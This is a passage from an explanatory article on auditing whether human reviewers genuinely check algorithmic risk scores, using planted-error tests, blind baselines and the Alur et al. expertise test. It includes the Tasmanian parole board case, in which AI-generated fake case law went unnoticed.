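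Staff were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that the staff's concern was justified. Staff corrected scores that were too high much less often, except at the top of the scale. In a parole case, a score that is too high could keep someone in prison.

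The hotline staff may have made these corrections without noticing that anything was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. The staff did use the tool, so they weren't resisting the wrong scores simply by ignoring every score. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

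Some of the recalculated scores also reflected later changes in a case, such as a new suspect, though the researchers think those changes mattered less than the fault. They suggest staff did well partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed. Parole board members who have always worked with a score may do worse.

The effect of an error's direction varies by setting. The paper cites a study of Maryland judges who received recommended sentences that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but more readily followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

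An auditor can plant errors in closed or mock files instead of waiting for real ones to appear. For example, the auditor can add another man's robbery conviction to the form, recalculate the score and leave the correct record elsewhere in the file. The auditor should count the error as caught only if the reviewer identifies the false entry, because a reviewer may override the score for an unrelated reason. Most test files should contain no errors, or reviewers will start hunting for them.

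An auditor can look for errors that already exist by recalculating scores in a random sample of past cases and checking how often reviewers followed the wrong ones. The agency would then have to reopen the cases of the people affected. Planting errors in live cases would be unacceptable, because a prisoner could be denied release over a made-up conviction. De-Arteaga and colleagues say a randomised trial of wrong scores in the field would not be ethically feasible.

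A planted-error test shows whether reviewers notice a particular kind of mistake when the file contains evidence of it. It does not show how common such mistakes are or whether reviewers would notice a flaw in the formula itself, such as a tendency to overestimate risk for women.

### An unplanned test in Tasmania

The Parole Board of Tasmania failed an unplanned test of this kind, although the errors were in generated text rather than a risk score, and the decision concerned a parole condition rather than release.

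Susan Neill-Fraser left prison on parole in 2022 after serving 13 years for murdering her partner. She maintains her innocence. The Human Rights Law Centre's *We’re fighting Tasmania’s parole board gag on free speech* describes a condition the board imposed in December 2024 that barred her from claiming innocence to any media outlet. In May 2025, after she challenged the condition in court, the board widened it to cover social media and statements through other people.

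According to The Queenslander's *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (2026), the state's Supreme Court heard that the board had relied on a "rationale document" by its secretary, which cited supporting cases that did not exist. The court also heard that the document's examples of similar conditions elsewhere were "AI hallucinations", false statements that an AI system had made up.

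According to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026), Neill-Fraser's lawyers told the court in August 2026 that the cases did not exist. The board withdrew the condition that month. On 15 September, Justice Stephen Estcourt declared the condition invalid because the board had denied her procedural fairness and the condition was legally unreasonable and uncertain. In The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser*, Sarah Schwartz, the Human Rights Law Centre's legal director, called the use of the document "deeply troubling".

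These errors should have been easy to catch, since anyone who looked up the cases would have failed to find them. The board had the document by May 2025, so the false cases went unchallenged for at least 15 months. Lawyers with a strong reason to look eventually found the errors, but a parolee without a lawyer would have been much less likely to do so.

One failure is not enough to determine how often the board misses errors, because the published accounts do not include how many other documents its members checked or corrected. Novaknown points out that the document was at least part of the reason for the decision, but not necessarily the only one. The board had cited the distress of the victim's family, so it might have imposed the condition anyway.

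The state government has since commissioned the advisory firm KordaMentha to review the board. Carolino (2026), in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*, reports that the firm will look for any other inaccurate AI-generated material put before the board and examine how members analyse the information they receive. If the firm checked every legal authority cited in a random sample of past documents, it could estimate how often false ones had gone undetected.

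### Stated reasons and the file

An auditor can check written reasons in much the same way, using a random sample that includes agreements as well as overrides. If a member refuses parole because of "recent violence", but the only violent incident in the file took place nine years ago, the reason is wrong. "Long criminal record" may be accurate, but the tool has probably counted it already.

To test whether the reasons are specific to each case, the auditor could remove the names from 20 written decisions and ask an independent reader to match each decision to the correct file out of five. Guessing would produce about four correct matches. If the reader got only five right, the reasons could apply to almost anyone.

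Even specific and accurate reasons may come after the decision rather than lead to it. The auditor could test for this by giving two groups of members the same mock file with different scores. If members who saw a low score praise the prisoner for completing two courses, and members who saw a high score complain that he completed only two, the score has probably shaped their reasons.

### Information the tool lacks

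The last check is whether reviewers have any useful knowledge that the tool lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. It works even when the tool is more accurate than the people.

The test compares cases that have the same inputs to the tool. Suppose two people under supervision have the same answers to every question on a checklist. An officer predicts that one will reoffend and the other will not, and both predictions come true. Swapping the predictions would make both wrong. If the officer knew nothing useful beyond the checklist, the opposite predictions would have been just as likely, so over many pairs with matching answers, swapping would improve the results about as often as it made them worse.

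Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient to hospital, and a standard score based on nine facts measured the risk. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts and checked what would happen if they swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair.

| Effect of swapping the two decisions | Pairs |
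|---|---|
| More errors | 42 |
| Fewer errors | 2 |
| No difference | 956 |

Most swaps made no difference because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Chance alone would have divided the other 44 pairs about evenly, so the doctors almost certainly knew something beyond the nine facts. For example, they may have asked about blood-thinning drugs, which the score ignores.

Yet the doctors' decisions were right for only 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right for 79%. The doctors were more cautious, sending home about 1% of the patients who turned out to need hospital care, compared with 27% under that rule. But a rule with a lower cut-off, which sent home only 2% of those patients, was right for 60% of patients overall.

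Passing this test would be strong evidence that at least some of a parole board's reviews were real, because a member who only copied the tool would treat identical cases the same way. If swapping the decisions usually improved the results instead, the members would still be using something beyond the tool, but it would be misleading them, as apparently happened to many of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

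A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one because the auditor may have had too few pairs. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs from the same hospitals, five swaps made the results worse and one made them better, which could have been chance. Identical pairs should be common with a short checklist like the PSA's nine factors but rare with RisCanvi's 43 questions. For a tool like RisCanvi, an auditor could match prisoners by their score instead.

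The selective labels problem is a bigger obstacle, since the test needs an outcome for both prisoners in a pair. The hospital researchers largely avoided it because they could see whether patients sent home came back. A parole auditor could have board members write down risk estimates and compare them with the outcomes of people who are later released, but the results might not apply to people the board refuses to release.

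Useful information may also make no difference to a decision. Suppose a tool puts a prisoner's risk at 20%, and an interview is equally likely to lower the estimate to 10% or raise it to 30%. A board that refuses parole above 35% would release the prisoner either way. With a cutoff of 25%, the interview would change the decision half the time.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. The value of consulting a reviewer equals the average loss from keeping the tool's choice once the reviewer's information is known. They compared five radiologists with a program that read chest X-rays for five conditions. With a cut-off of one in two, the radiologist's reading would have changed the decision in some cases for all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, but with a cut-off of five in six, this was true for only seven,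 although the readings were the same.

A board with little time might give its longest reviews to prisoners near the cut-off. But it would still need to check the other prisoners' records, because a conviction recorded by mistake can make a score very wrong.

### A worked audit

A hypothetical parole board agreed with its risk tool in 960 of 1,000 cases. In a separate random sample of 200 cases, members recorded a decision before they saw the score. Auditors gave the board 40 closed or mock files with planted errors, mixed in with many error-free files.

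| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when members saw the score | 960 of 1,000 (96%) | 95–97% |
| Agreement before members saw the score | 140 of 200 (70%) | 63–76% |
| Planted errors caught | 6 of 40 (15%) | 7–29% |

Members disagreed with the tool in 30 of every 100 cases when they decided without the score, and in four when they had it. The score removed about 87% of the disagreements, compared with about 20% in the Wisconsin bail trial.

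Members could reply that they chose to follow the tool because it predicts better than they do. The planted errors weaken that defence, because nobody has a good reason to follow a score based on another man's conviction. Even if the true catch rate were 29%, the top of the interval, members would miss about seven in ten of these errors.

Together, the results are good evidence that most of this board's reviews are nominal. They do not prove that every review is nominal or that every member reviews this way, and they do not show that the board would make better decisions without the tool.

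The verdict depends heavily on each number. In the table below, each of the last two columns changes one result from the original audit.

| | Original audit | Higher blind baseline | More errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the score shown | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement without the score | 70% | **95%** | 70% |
| Planted errors caught | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 | **30 of 40** |
| Verdict | Mostly nominal review | Little sign of deference in ordinary cases, but poor checking | Strong reliance on the score, with real checking |

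If the blind baseline is 95%, the score barely changes what members decide, and the 96% agreement rate is no cause for concern. Members would still do little to protect a prisoner whose record contains a false entry, so the board would need to improve its data checks.

If members caught 30 of the 40 errors, the interval would run from about 60% to 86%. They would still follow the score in most cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, but they would usually notice errors in its inputs.

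### How an audit can mislead

Reviewers who know that someone is watching may read more carefully until the audit ends. If a board's override rate had been 4% for a year and rose to 9% in the month of the audit, that month would be a poor guide to its normal work. The auditor can compare the audit's results with older logs. The agency can also tell staff that test files will arrive during the year without saying when.

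An override quota would make the figures look better without improving the review. If the agency required a 10% override rate, a board that now overrides 4% of scores would need 60 more overrides in every 1,000 cases. Members could choose those cases at random, and some prisoners would be refused parole only to meet the quota. Members could also meet a target for catching planted errors by questioning every entry, so the auditor should also count how often they question correct ones.

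The result also depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. Almost anyone would notice that a 20-year-old's file lists a conviction from 30 years ago, but few would notice a wrong date in a long list of offences. An agency that wanted a good result could plant only obvious errors, so someone outside the agency should choose the errors and publish examples after the test.

Small samples make catch rates uncertain, especially for individual reviewers. If a board caught two of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 6% to 51%, which is too wide to be much use. Even 40 test files, split among eight board members, would give each only five. A member who normally catches 30% of errors would miss all five about 17% of the time, so an agency should not discipline anyone on that evidence.
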